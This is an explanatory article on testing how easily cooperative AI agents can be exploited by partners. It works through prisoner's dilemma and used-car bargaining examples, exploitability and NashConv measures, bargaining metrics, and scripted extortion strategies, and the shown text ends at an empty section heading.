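# Exploitability testing of cooperative agents: lowball, best-responding and adversarially trained partners

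## What an agent's score against its own copy leaves out

Exploitability testing measures how much a partner can take from an AI agent that is willing to cooperate. An agent here is a program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. It might bargain over a price, share a resource with other programs, or play a simple game that models these situations. Many agents now run on large language models, while much of the older research used smaller neural networks that learned by trial and error.

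The easiest way to test whether an agent cooperates is to have it interact with a copy of itself, which researchers call self-play. This needs no second agent, and a high self-play score is somewhat informative, since the agent has to find a cooperative outcome and stay with it. But whoever deploys an agent rarely controls which partners it meets. Some will open with a very low offer, some will break agreements, and some may have practised against that very agent. Exploitability tests use partners like these.

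### A dilemma and a bargain

Much of the research uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 (the temptation) and the exploited cooperator earns 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. This structure is called a social dilemma. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is an equal loss for the other, so two players can't both gain by cooperating.

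In the repeated version, the same two players meet for several rounds, often ten, and remember what happened, so a player can respond to a defection later. A small rule change can turn the game into a contest. *Skill Issue* (2026), a study of whether language models keep their skills across languages, uses the same payoffs but declares the player with more points the winner. In the examples below, each player simply tries to get as many points for itself as it can.

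The other common setting is bargaining. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), which tests whether agents stay loyal to the person who instructed them, includes a used-car seller who asks $15,000 and will walk away below $11,500. The walk-away price is the seller's reservation value, the worst terms on which the seller is no worse off than with no deal. With a hypothetical buyer who would pay up to $15,500, the surplus (the total gain from a deal over no deal) is $4,000, or 40 units of $100. Any price between the two reservation values leaves both sides better off, and the haggling determines how they split the surplus. At $13,500 each side gets 20 units, while at $11,600 the buyer gets 39 and the seller gets 1.

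### Ten rounds, worked out

Three strategies illustrate the problem with self-play. Always Cooperate cooperates in every round and Always Defect defects in every round, whatever the partner does. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's previous move.

When Always Cooperate plays ten rounds against its copy, both cooperate throughout and each earns 10 × 3 = 30. Two copies of tit-for-tat do the same, because each opens with cooperation and defects only after the other has defected. The two records are identical, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the strategies.

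Against Always Defect, Always Cooperate earns 0 over ten rounds while its partner earns 50. Tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round, then defects and earns 1 point in each of the remaining nine, for a total of 9 against its partner's 14.

The two strategies differ in pliability, the tendency to keep cooperating or conceding when the partner takes advantage of it. Always Cooperate is as pliable as possible because it cooperates whatever its partner does, while tit-for-tat cooperates only once with a partner that always defects.

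Learned agents can also cooperate with their own copies but differ in how they fare against defectors. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) trained agents on Coins, a game in which two players collect coloured coins and taking a coin of the other player's colour costs the other player points. Agents trained to maximise the joint reward learned to pick up only coins of their own colour, but a defector can exploit an agent that always cooperates. The paper's alternative, a learned variant of tit-for-tat called amTFT, also mostly cooperated with its own copy but resisted exploitation by defectors.

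### Why a copy conceals pliability

An agent that cooperates until provoked never receives a low offer from its own copy, so playing the two together doesn't test how it responds to one. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, computed how often each of 25 language models cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 92.8% and 4.5%, which is close to tit-for-tat. If two copies cooperated throughout a run, there would be no defections from which to calculate the second figure.

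Agents that always cooperate with their own copies can respond quite differently to a defector. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) describes fifty-round games with four older open models. When the prompt asked only for an action, the three larger models cooperated with their copies in every round, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, defected almost every time. The larger models also stopped cooperating when paired with Llama-3-8B. This is fairly good news for a tester worried about exploitation, because it shows that the larger models don't cooperate unconditionally, which their self-play scores alone could not have shown.

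Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. They gave GPT-5.2 the same strategic instructions in different layouts and ran ten-round games with the payoffs above. The model cooperated with its copy 98% of the time when the instructions were in plain prose and 97% when they were in a small table. Against four fixed opponents (tit-for-tat, a random player, Always Cooperate and Always Defect), the two versions' cooperation rates differed by 59 percentage points on average. Two agents can therefore look interchangeable in self-play and behave very differently with other partners. The average ignores the direction of each difference, so it does not show which version is more exploitable. Self-play can also overstate how differently two agents treat other partners. A bulleted layout cut cooperation between copies by 75 points compared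 with prose, but shifted behaviour against the fixed opponents by only 27 points on average.

Another problem is that many evaluations of cooperation report the total payoff, which doesn't show how the payoff is divided. In the car sale, a 39/1 split of the 40 units is as efficient as a 20/20 split. Even a price of $11,000, which leaves the seller 5 units worse off than no sale, gives the buyer 45 and keeps the total at 40. Averaging over roles does not help in self-play, because the agent's copy gains whatever the agent loses by selling badly. The average over the two roles is 20 at any price. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total can even be higher when a player is easier to exploit. Against Always Defect, Always Cooperate and its partner earn 50 points between them, while tit-for-tat and its partner earn 23.

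*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, gives a more useful breakdown than the total alone. It distinguishes whether the agent creates value, transfers value to the other side, or destroys it through delay or by accepting a deal that is worse than none. A high total by itself shows only that value was created.

Copies also tend to share habits that outsiders lack. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) takes up the philosopher David Lewis's notion of a convention, a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions, such as which side of the road to drive on. AI researchers saw the problem with private conventions clearly in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where agents that scored well together failed with partners trained separately. Pairing agents that were built by different teams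 or trained separately is usually called cross-play.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, reproduced the failure in a very small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for free. Bob sees only the light and guesses the animal, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can also pay 5 points to remove the wall between them, which guarantees the pair 5 overall. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat" and so coordinated well with itself. GPT-5.2, in Bob's seat, took the light to mean "dog". Scores between different models fell well below the safe 5. (Copies do not always share a convention either. When the experimenters told the models that they were playing with an identical instance, coordination got worse.)

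Neither player can exploit the other in that game, because both receive the same payoff. In a bargain their interests differ, and the other side may be able to exploit a habit that works between copies. *Project Deal* (2026) was an office marketplace in which Anthropic's Claude models traded employees' belongings for them. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 asked for about $75 for an old folding bike, another offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. Splitting the difference is quick and looks fair when both opening numbers are sensible. But a buyer who knew that the seller always splits could offer $35 and pay $55 instead of $65.

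### Compliant, best-responding and worst-case partners

When an agent plays with a partner other than its own copy, the result depends on the partner's objective. A compliant partner cooperates and takes no advantage of the agent. A best-responding partner maximises its own return against this particular agent. A worst-case partner minimises the agent's return, regardless of its own. People sometimes call both best-responding and worst-case partners "adversaries", but the two can behave very differently.

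Tit-for-tat shows the difference. If the partner knows that the game lasts ten rounds, its best response is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. The partner then earns 27 + 5 = 32, and tit-for-tat earns 27. Defecting in the ninth round as well would earn the partner only 30. The worst-case partner defects in every round, which limits tit-for-tat to 9.

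| Partner over ten rounds | Always Cooperate earns | Its partner earns | Tit-for-tat earns | Its partner earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own copy | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Compliant | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Best-responding | 0 | 50 | 27 | 32 |
| Worst-case | 0 | 50 | 9 | 14 |

The greedy and malicious partners play the same way against Always Cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, the malicious partner gives up 18 of its own points to lower the agent's score by 18. A saboteur might do that, but a self-interested trading partner has no reason to. The rows for the copy and the compliant partner are identical, so a good self-play score should reassure a tester about as much as a good score against a partner that never tries to exploit the agent.

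*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark that uses a variant of the board game Diplomacy, reported cooperation and resistance to exploitation separately. It treated high welfare in self-play as evidence only that an agent can cooperate with itself. It also built exploiters to play alongside the agents, estimated what those exploiters could gain, and found that the agents did not deter them.

### Who bears the loss

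A pliable agent loses points in a laboratory game, but when it acts for someone, that person (the principal) loses money or goods. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* points out that an agent can keep all its principal's secrets and still give in on price under pressure.

Project Deal gives some idea of how much money is involved and how easily the differences go unnoticed. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market for 69 employees. In two of them every agent ran on Opus 4.5, so the model was in effect trading with itself. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Deals between two Opus agents averaged $18.63, while deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18. Those averages don't control for which items were sold. For the same item, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller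 and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The folding bike that had sold for $65 went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the selling agent.

The participants did not notice these gaps. On a seven-point fairness scale with 4 in the middle, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic had not made the market especially adversarial, so the gaps arose in ordinary haggling, with no partner trained to find Haiku's weak points. In an all-Opus market, such losses would largely cancel out on average, because one Opus user's loss on a price would be another Opus user's gain.

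Telling an agent to bargain harder may not help much. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices in Project Deal once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. In Anthropic's more controlled sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), an agent's model again affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated consumer purchases, likewise concluded that people with less capable agents face significant financial losses against stronger ones. An agent may also lose because it misjudges what an item is worth, rather than because it is pliable.

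The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists exploitability among the properties researchers should evaluate in agents. Exploitability covers how easily others can exploit an agent, and whether the agent protects itself or penalizes those who try. The Foundation prefers measuring such properties one at a time to running more toy games, because it doubts that results from those games carry over to real settings.

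Testers need a partner that challenges the agent. They can script one in advance, as with Always Defect, or draw one from a population of agents that the tested agent has never played with. They can also freeze the agent and train a partner to exploit it, or use a bargainer that makes lowball offers and applies pressure tactics. If the agent is still learning, the partner can also try to shape what it learns. Formal exploitability measures quantify the partner's gain relative to a baseline that the tester has to name.

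## Measuring how much a partner can take

### Exploitability in zero-sum games

The standard measure of exploitability comes from zero-sum games such as two-player poker. Each of these games has a value, the average result that a player can guarantee itself by playing as well as possible. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define a strategy's exploitability as what a best-responding opponent wins beyond that value:

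exploitability of A = (the most an opponent can average against A) − (the value of the game to the opponent)

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the game's value is 0 for both players. If a player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, averaging 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points. No other reply does better, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who throws all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

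NashConv applies the same idea to everyone in the game at once. For each player, the tester finds the most that player could earn by switching strategy while the others stay as they are:

NashConv = the sum, over all players, of (best possible return against the others' strategies − current return)

NashConv is zero exactly when no player can gain by changing strategy alone, that is, at a Nash equilibrium. If two copies of the rock-heavy player meet, each earns 0 and could earn 0.25 by switching to paper, so their NashConv is 0.5.

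Papers define "exploitability" differently. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses the term for the sum itself, while *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) divide the sum by the number of players. The rock-heavy pair therefore scores 0.5 under the first definition and 0.25 under the second.

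Ordinary match results can badly understate exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc, a very small version of poker, and it lost to a near-equilibrium strategy by about 0.72 points a game. The agent's NashConv was 4.78, or 2.39 per player, slightly worse than the 4.74 of an agent that plays at random. The near-equilibrium strategy was not tailored to the agent's weaknesses, and a best responder could have won about three times as much.

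Even in zero-sum games, though, exploitability is an incomplete measure of how good a strategy is. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also considering how much training an exploiter needs. An unexploitable strategy can fail to take advantage of a weak opponent. Against someone who always throws rock, a player who chooses among rock, paper and scissors with equal probability only breaks even on average, while always throwing paper would win a point a round.

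### When both sides can gain

In a zero-sum game, the agent loses whatever a best responder gains, so the opponent that earns the most also hurts the agent most, and one number measures both. This does not hold in a social dilemma or a bargain. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the partner that hurts tit-for-tat most earns only 14 points, while the best responder earns 32.

A game may also have no single value to measure from. *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2004) uses the game of Chicken, in which each player either dares or yields. If one dares and the other yields, the darer gets 4 and the yielder gets 1. If both yield, each gets 2, and if both dare, each gets 0. It is an equilibrium for the first player to dare and the second to yield, and another for them to do the reverse, so a player gets 4 in one equilibrium and 1 in the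 other. A tester therefore has to choose a baseline, such as what the partner would earn by copying the agent, and report it.

NashConv doesn't need a game value, so a tester can compute it for any game. But it measures how far the players are from equilibrium, not how much one of them is losing. Two copies of Always Cooperate earn 30 each over ten rounds, and each could earn 50 by defecting throughout, so their NashConv is 20 + 20 = 40. If Always Cooperate plays Always Defect instead, the defector already earns the maximum of 50, while the cooperator earns 0 and could earn 10 by defecting too. NashConv falls to 10, even though the cooperator's payoff has dropped from 30 to the lowest possible.

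Another reason to be careful about applying results from poker or Go is that these games are zero-sum. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), which studies zero-sum games, notes that agents trained in them should be harder to exploit than agents trained in games where both sides can gain, because agents of the second kind may have learned to cooperate in an exploitable way.

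### Three agents, four numbers

A cooperative agent has four quantities that are useful to separate. The table gives them for three simple strategies in a prisoner's dilemma that both players know will last ten rounds.

| Agent | Self-play return | Partner's gain from best-responding rather than copying the agent | Agent's return against that best responder | Agent's return against a worst-case adversary |
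| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 2 | 27 | 9 |
| Always Defect | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Always Cooperate is the easiest case. A partner that defects in all ten rounds earns 50, which is 20 more than a copy of the agent would, and leaves the agent with 0, the lowest possible score.

Defecting against tit-for-tat usually lowers the partner's score. Suppose the partner defects for m rounds in a row and then goes back to cooperating. It earns 5 in the first of those rounds, 1 in each of the others, and 0 in the round when it cooperates again, for a total of m + 4. Cooperating throughout those m + 1 rounds would have earned 3m + 3, so the partner always loses points, 2m − 1 in all. If it defects until the end of the game, it avoids the round that earns 0. It then earns m + 4 instead of 3m, a gain of 4 − 2m. That is 2 points for one round,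 nothing for two, and a loss for anything longer. The partner's best plan is therefore to defect only in round ten, which gives tit-for-tat a score of 27.

The worst-case adversary can hold tit-for-tat to 0 points only in a round when tit-for-tat cooperates, which it does in round one and after any round in which the adversary cooperated. Cooperating to set up another such round gives tit-for-tat 3 points if it is cooperating at the time and 5 if it is defecting. Defecting in every round gives tit-for-tat less, a total of 9 points.

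Against Always Defect, the partner gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so its best response is to defect every round. It earns 10, the same as a copy of the agent would, so its gain is 0. The agent also earns 10. An adversary can't lower this, because cooperating in any round would give the agent 5 instead of 1.

The table's last column is easiest to interpret by comparing it with the security level, the return an agent can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. The security level here is 10, because any agent can secure 1 point a round by defecting, and no agent can get more than that against a partner that always defects. Tit-for-tat falls 1 point short of this level because it opens with cooperation, and Always Cooperate falls short by all 10 points.

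By exploitability alone, Always Defect is the best agent in the table. Nobody gains anything by best-responding to it, and it never drops below its security level. With its own copy, however, it earns a third of what the other two earn with theirs. No agent can get a perfect exploitability score in this game and still cooperate with its copy. If two players ever cooperate, there is a last round in which one of them does. That player could earn more by defecting from that round on, because its partner was already going to defect in all the later rounds. A zero score therefore requires ten rounds of mutual defection, so exploitability should be reported with a cooperation score.

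A best responder gains its 2 points against tit-for-tat only because it knows when the game ends. If the players know only that another round will follow with a fixed probability of at least two-thirds, a partner can't gain anything by defecting against tit-for-tat. A conditional cooperator can therefore look slightly exploitable or not exploitable at all, depending on whether the last round is known.

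*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* shows the same pattern in trained agents playing Coins. It reports each agent's return with its own copy and a safety score, which is the agent's return against a defector minus what a defector would have earned in its place. The pure cooperator scored 68 with its copy and −58 for safety, the pure defector scored 2 and 0, and the learned tit-for-tat scored 63 and −16. An agent called Grim, which cooperates until its partner makes one unexpected move and then defects for good, also scored 2 and 0 because it mistook harmless differences in play for defections. The safety score alone would not have revealed this problem.

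The paper's third measure is a partner's payoff from always cooperating with the agent minus its payoff from always defecting. For the table's strategies, this is −20 for Always Cooperate, 30 − 14 = 16 for tit-for-tat and −10 for Always Defect. The measure is an easily computed substitute for finding a best response, but it compares only two fixed strategies, so it would miss the profitable defection in round ten.

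With more players, a bad agent can also get a low exploitability score by coordinating with copies of itself. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) placed one exploiter among six copies of an agent in the board game Diplomacy. The paper warns that the copies could do well on this test without being good at the game, for example by all playing prearranged moves and uniting against anyone who deviates.

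### Ties between best responses

The column for the best responder is ambiguous when both sides can gain, because two replies can give the partner the same payoff but give the agent very different ones. This doesn't happen in a zero-sum game, where the partner's payoff determines the agent's.

In the car sale example, the seller will walk away below $11,500 and the buyer would pay up to $15,500. Suppose the tested agent is the buyer and makes a final offer of exactly $11,500. The seller is equally well off with or without the deal, so accepting and refusing are both best responses. The agent gets the whole $4,000 surplus if the seller accepts and nothing if the seller refuses.

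*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) reports exploitability for zero-sum games, but for other games it gives the agent's return against the best response that breaks ties in the agent's favour. This is reasonable when the agent could easily have broken the tie itself. For example, an offer of $11,600 gives the seller a reason to accept and still leaves the buyer $3,900. Where no small concession would break the tie, the convention makes the agent look harder to exploit than it is, and it would be safer to report the agent's highest and lowest returns across all the tied responses.

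A tester can't assume that an unfamiliar partner will help another agent whenever doing so doesn't reduce the partner's own reward. Powers and Shoham built a learning algorithm that chooses, among actions equally good for itself, the one that gives its opponent the most reward. They found that when the algorithm failed to get the highest reward in a game, this rule often seemed to be the reason.

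Near-ties are also a problem in large games, where testers have to use learned approximations of a best response. Against tit-for-tat, a partner earns 30 either by cooperating throughout or by defecting in the last two rounds, but tit-for-tat earns 30 in the first case and 25 in the second. An exploiter that missed the slightly better plan of defecting only in the last round could settle on either, and the agent's measured return would depend on which.

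### The Powers and Shoham criteria

Powers and Shoham proposed three criteria that combine these numbers for algorithms that learn while playing a repeated game. The criteria use average payoff per round. Targeted optimality requires the algorithm to earn nearly as much as a best response would against a class of opponents the designer chooses. Safety requires it to earn at least close to its security level against any opponent. Compatibility requires it to do nearly as well against a copy of itself as it would in an efficient equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other. If there are several efficient equilibria, the standard is the one with the lowest payoff for the player.

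"Nearly" here means that for any margin ε and failure probability δ, however small, the algorithm must come within ε of each target with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of rounds this takes must grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes in the game and the range of payoffs.

Safety corresponds to the table's last column. Always Cooperate fails because it scores 0 points a round, below the security level of 1. Tit-for-tat averages 0.9 points a round over ten rounds. Its total is 1 point short regardless of the game's length, so the shortfall per round approaches zero as the game gets longer.

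Compatibility corresponds to the self-play column, but the formal criterion requires only 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Even Always Defect passes. A test for cooperation should require the 3 points a round that two tit-for-tat players earn. Powers and Shoham themselves use tit-for-tat's 3 points to criticise an older standard, which required learners to settle on a fixed strategy.

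Targeted optimality also accounts for how much the agent itself fails to earn, which the table leaves out. Always Defect gets 14 against tit-for-tat, when a best response would get 32, so it fails the criterion if tit-for-tat is in the target class. Tit-for-tat gets 30 against Always Cooperate, when a best response would get 50. The criterion therefore requires an agent to exploit unconditional cooperators if the target class includes them. A developer who doesn't want that has to leave them out of the class or change the payoffs.

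None of the three criteria covers the agent's return against a partner that best-responds to it, and this gap matters in practice. Powers and Shoham proved that their algorithm meets all three when the target class is opponents who draw their moves from the same distribution in every round. The algorithm starts by trying to bully its opponent, switches to a best response if the opponent seems to belong to that class, and falls back on its safest strategy if its average return drops below the security level. In a tournament over a large collection of games, it did better than the other learning algorithms against nearly every opponent. But it always gave in to a pure bully, a strategy that commits to whatever gives it the highest return once the other side has adapted.

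In Chicken, giving in means yielding to a player who always dares, which earns 1 point while the bully takes 4. The security level in Chicken is also 1, because yielding guarantees that much and nothing guarantees more. So the algorithm satisfies the safety criterion in full while its partner walks off with four-fifths of the points. (The bullies had their own problem: with their copies, they finished near the bottom.)

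### Measures for bargaining

In a bargain, an agent can always refuse, so its security level is the value of no deal. Four measures are common, and each can make a weak negotiator look good. In an invented example for comparing them, two agents each try ten times to sell the car from the earlier example. The eager seller closes eight deals at $12,000 and one at $11,000, and fails once. The stubborn seller closes five deals at $13,500 and fails five times.

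| Measure | Eager seller | Stubborn seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deal rate | 90% | 50% |
| Surplus share in profitable deals | 12.5% | 50% |
| Shortfall from an equal split | 37.5 points | 0 |
| Deals worse than no deal | 10% | 0% |
| Average gain per attempt | $350 | $1,000 |

The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, so it doesn't measure how good the terms are. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in bargaining with a simulated partner whose private limits the testers knew. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached a deal in 99.9% of the cases where one was possible, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 99.3%, but Doubao kept 52% of the surplus in its deals while Claude kept 70%. A crude rule that gave up 30% of its remaining bargaining room with every offer also reached a deal in 99.9% of these cases, but kept only 39% of the surplus.

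Surplus share measures how much of the gain from a deal each side gets. For a buyer with limit b, a seller with limit s and a price p, the buyer's share is (b − p)/(b − s) and the seller's is (p − s)/(b − s). This leaves out negotiations that end without a deal, so *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by surplus share times deal rate. In its 15,000 negotiations between five older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet had both the lowest surplus share (24.3%) and the lowest deal rate (86.4%), for a score of 21%.

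Their score is slightly flawed as a measure of exploitation because the share counts only deals that neither side should have refused, while the deal rate counts every agreement. The eager seller would score 12.5% × 90% = 11.25%, although its real gain, after the loss on the $11,000 sale, is $350 out of $4,000, or 8.75%. Both measures also ignore time. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents captured 95.4% of the possible surplus but took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for the theoretical benchmark. When the study penalized waiting, the delay used up 21% to 34% of the surplus.

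Measuring the shortfall from a fair split requires a definition of "fair", usually the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses a setting where each extra dollar on the price transfers a dollar of gain from the buyer to the seller, and where both sides gain zero if they don't reach a deal. The product is then (b − p)(p − s), which is largest at p = (b + s)/2, halfway between the two limits, or $13,500 for the car. If the two sides valued money differently, the solution could be a different price.

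A shortfall from the midpoint doesn't prove that anyone exploited the agent. When both agents knew each other's limits, the five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested settled, on average, within 7% of the surplus from the midpoint. When only one side knew both limits, theory predicts that the informed side would take most of the surplus. Instead, the uninformed side did better with every model, apparently because it opened with a demanding offer and the informed side drifted towards it. An informed seller who ended up well below the midpoint did far worse than theory predicts, but its partner had only asked for a lot without knowing the seller's limit.

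The choice of baseline can change the result a good deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the most capable Qwen model kept 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' best models. That is 23 points short of an equal split. But Qwen models kept only 30% on average when they sold to their own copies, so by that baseline other companies' models took just 3 points more than a copy would. (The self-play figure ranged from 9% to 47% across Qwen models of different sizes, so the family average is a rough guide to any one of them.)

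Deals worse than no deal are the clearest failures, because the agent could have avoided them by refusing. A high deal rate can hide them. Agents in the same study reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, but with the least capable group of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side. For the most capable group, the figure was 0.0%. Counting these deals doesn't measure the size of the losses, and it misses a partner that always leaves the agent with a deal exactly as good as no deal.

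The rate also depends heavily on the partner. Bergemann and colleagues included 200 items for which no mutually acceptable price existed, so any sale would leave at least one side worse off. As the seller, GPT-4.1 accepted a price below its own limit in 11.5% of these cases when the buyer was OpenAI's o3. Its average across all five buyers, including its own copy, was 2.3%. Since 11.5% divided by five is 2.3%, GPT-4.1 made all of these mistakes against o3 and none against the other four buyers.

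## Scripted defectors and extortioners in repeated games

The easiest test partner to build is a script, a strategy that the tester writes before the game starts. It needs no training, and every agent faces the same script, so the tester can compare results across models. A script can react to the agent, as tit-for-tat does, or choose its moves at random, as long as its rules and probabilities stay fixed.

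### What the simple scripts test

Always Defect tests whether an agent stops cooperating with a partner that never cooperates. Each round of cooperation earns the agent 0 points instead of the 1 it would get by defecting, so its shortfall is the number of rounds in which it cooperated. But an agent that defects from the first round gets a perfect result, so testers also need a script that rewards cooperation, such as tit-for-tat.

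*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) shows why testing against both Always Defect and tit-for-tat is necessary. It ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, in 250 thirty-round games against five scripts. The model recognised Always Defect early in its reasoning and defected, so a test with that script alone would have made it look like a sensible agent that protects itself. It also learned to exploit Always Cooperate, in one game cooperating for seven rounds and then defecting for the other 23. Against tit-for-tat, however, its final identification of its partner was wrong in almost half of the rounds. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had identified the partner correctly earlier in its reasoning and then revised its answer. As mutual defections filled the ten rounds of history it could see, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat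 for Always Defect and kept defecting, which kept its partner defecting too.

A partner that defects once and then cooperates tests forgiveness. Suppose it cooperates for three rounds, defects in the fourth, and cooperates for the remaining six. Tit-for-tat retaliates once and then resumes cooperating, and both players finish with 29 points. An agent that never forgives gets 39 and leaves the partner with 14. The unforgiving agent scores higher only because the scripted partner never retaliates, so the agent's moves are a better measure of forgiveness than its score.

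Affonso tested models against 13 scripted partners in the prisoner's dilemma and measured forgiveness as the rate at which a model cooperates just after its partner has defected. This rate was 0.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 83.6% and 62.8% after the partner had cooperated. Affonso classifies these models as grudge-holders. That may be right, but the rates pool all partners, including Always Defect, which an agent has no reason to forgive. The low rates therefore show that the models stop cooperating after a defection, but not whether they would resume cooperating with a partner that had defected only once.

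Llama 3.3 70B had the oddest profile, cooperating more often after its partner defected (22.2%) than after its partner cooperated (14.3%). Affonso calls it exploitable because it rewarded defection, although the gain from exploiting it would be small. If the 22.2% rate held in the standard game, a partner that always defected would average about 1.9 points a round, compared with 5 against Always Cooperate.

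### Extortion

Always Defect gives an agent no reason to cooperate. An extortioner does give it a reason, but keeps most of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can enforce such a relationship alone, with a strategy that remembers only the previous round. Over a long game, whatever the partner does, average payoffs per round satisfy

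extortioner's payoff − 1 = χ × (partner's payoff − 1)

The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, the extortioner gains three points above the mutual-defection payoff for every point the partner gains above it.

To see how this works, write each round's outcome with the extortioner's move first, so that DC means the extortioner defected and the partner cooperated. The extortioner's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one after each possible outcome: p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD). Let v(CC), v(CD), v(DC) and v(DD) be the fractions of rounds that end in each outcome over a long game. The extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so its average change from one round to the next must be zero:

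v(CC)·[p(CC) − 1] + v(CD)·[p(CD) − 1] + v(DC)·p(DC) + v(DD)·p(DD) = 0

The partner's behaviour affects the fractions, but the extortioner alone controls the four terms that multiply them. It makes each of these terms proportional to

(own payoff − 1) − χ × (partner's payoff − 1)

for that outcome. The equation then requires the long-run average of this expression to be zero, which is the relationship the extortioner wanted. Press and Dyson reach the same result by making the determinant of a matrix vanish, and so named these strategies "zero-determinant" strategies.

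With χ = 3, the expression equals −4 for CC, −13 for CD, 7 for DC and 0 for DD. Dividing by 13 gives valid probabilities. The extortioner cooperates with probability 9/13 after mutual cooperation and 7/13 after exploiting its partner, and never cooperates after its partner defects.

Against a partner that always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds in the long run. The partner averages 7 × 3/11 = 1.91 points per round, and the extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73. The extortioner therefore gains 2.73 over the mutual-defection payoff of 1, which is three times the partner's gain of 0.91, as required. This is a bad deal for the partner, but it still earns nearly twice what it would from mutual defection. In a long game, the partner can't do better than full cooperation, which also maximizes the extortioner's payoff.

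An agent that only tries to raise its own score will therefore tend to give in. Press and Dyson simulated a player that repeatedly made small improvements to its strategy against an extortioner with χ = 5. In all ten runs they plot, the player ended up cooperating fully, scoring about 1.59 points a round to the extortioner's 3.94.

It is less clear whether an agent should give in. By refusing to cooperate with the χ = 3 extortioner, the agent loses 0.91 points a round and the extortioner loses 2.73. Refusing could be worthwhile if the extortioner might offer better terms, but it is pointless if the extortioner's strategy is fixed. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. A scripted extortioner never changes its terms, so an agent loses points in the extortion test for a refusal that might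 be sensible against a partner that can adapt.

Extortioners also do badly with one another, since two that open with defection never start cooperating. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that less coercive strategies replace extortioners in an evolving population. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that "generous" zero-determinant strategies, which forgive defectors, do well in all but the smallest populations.

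### How people respond to extortion

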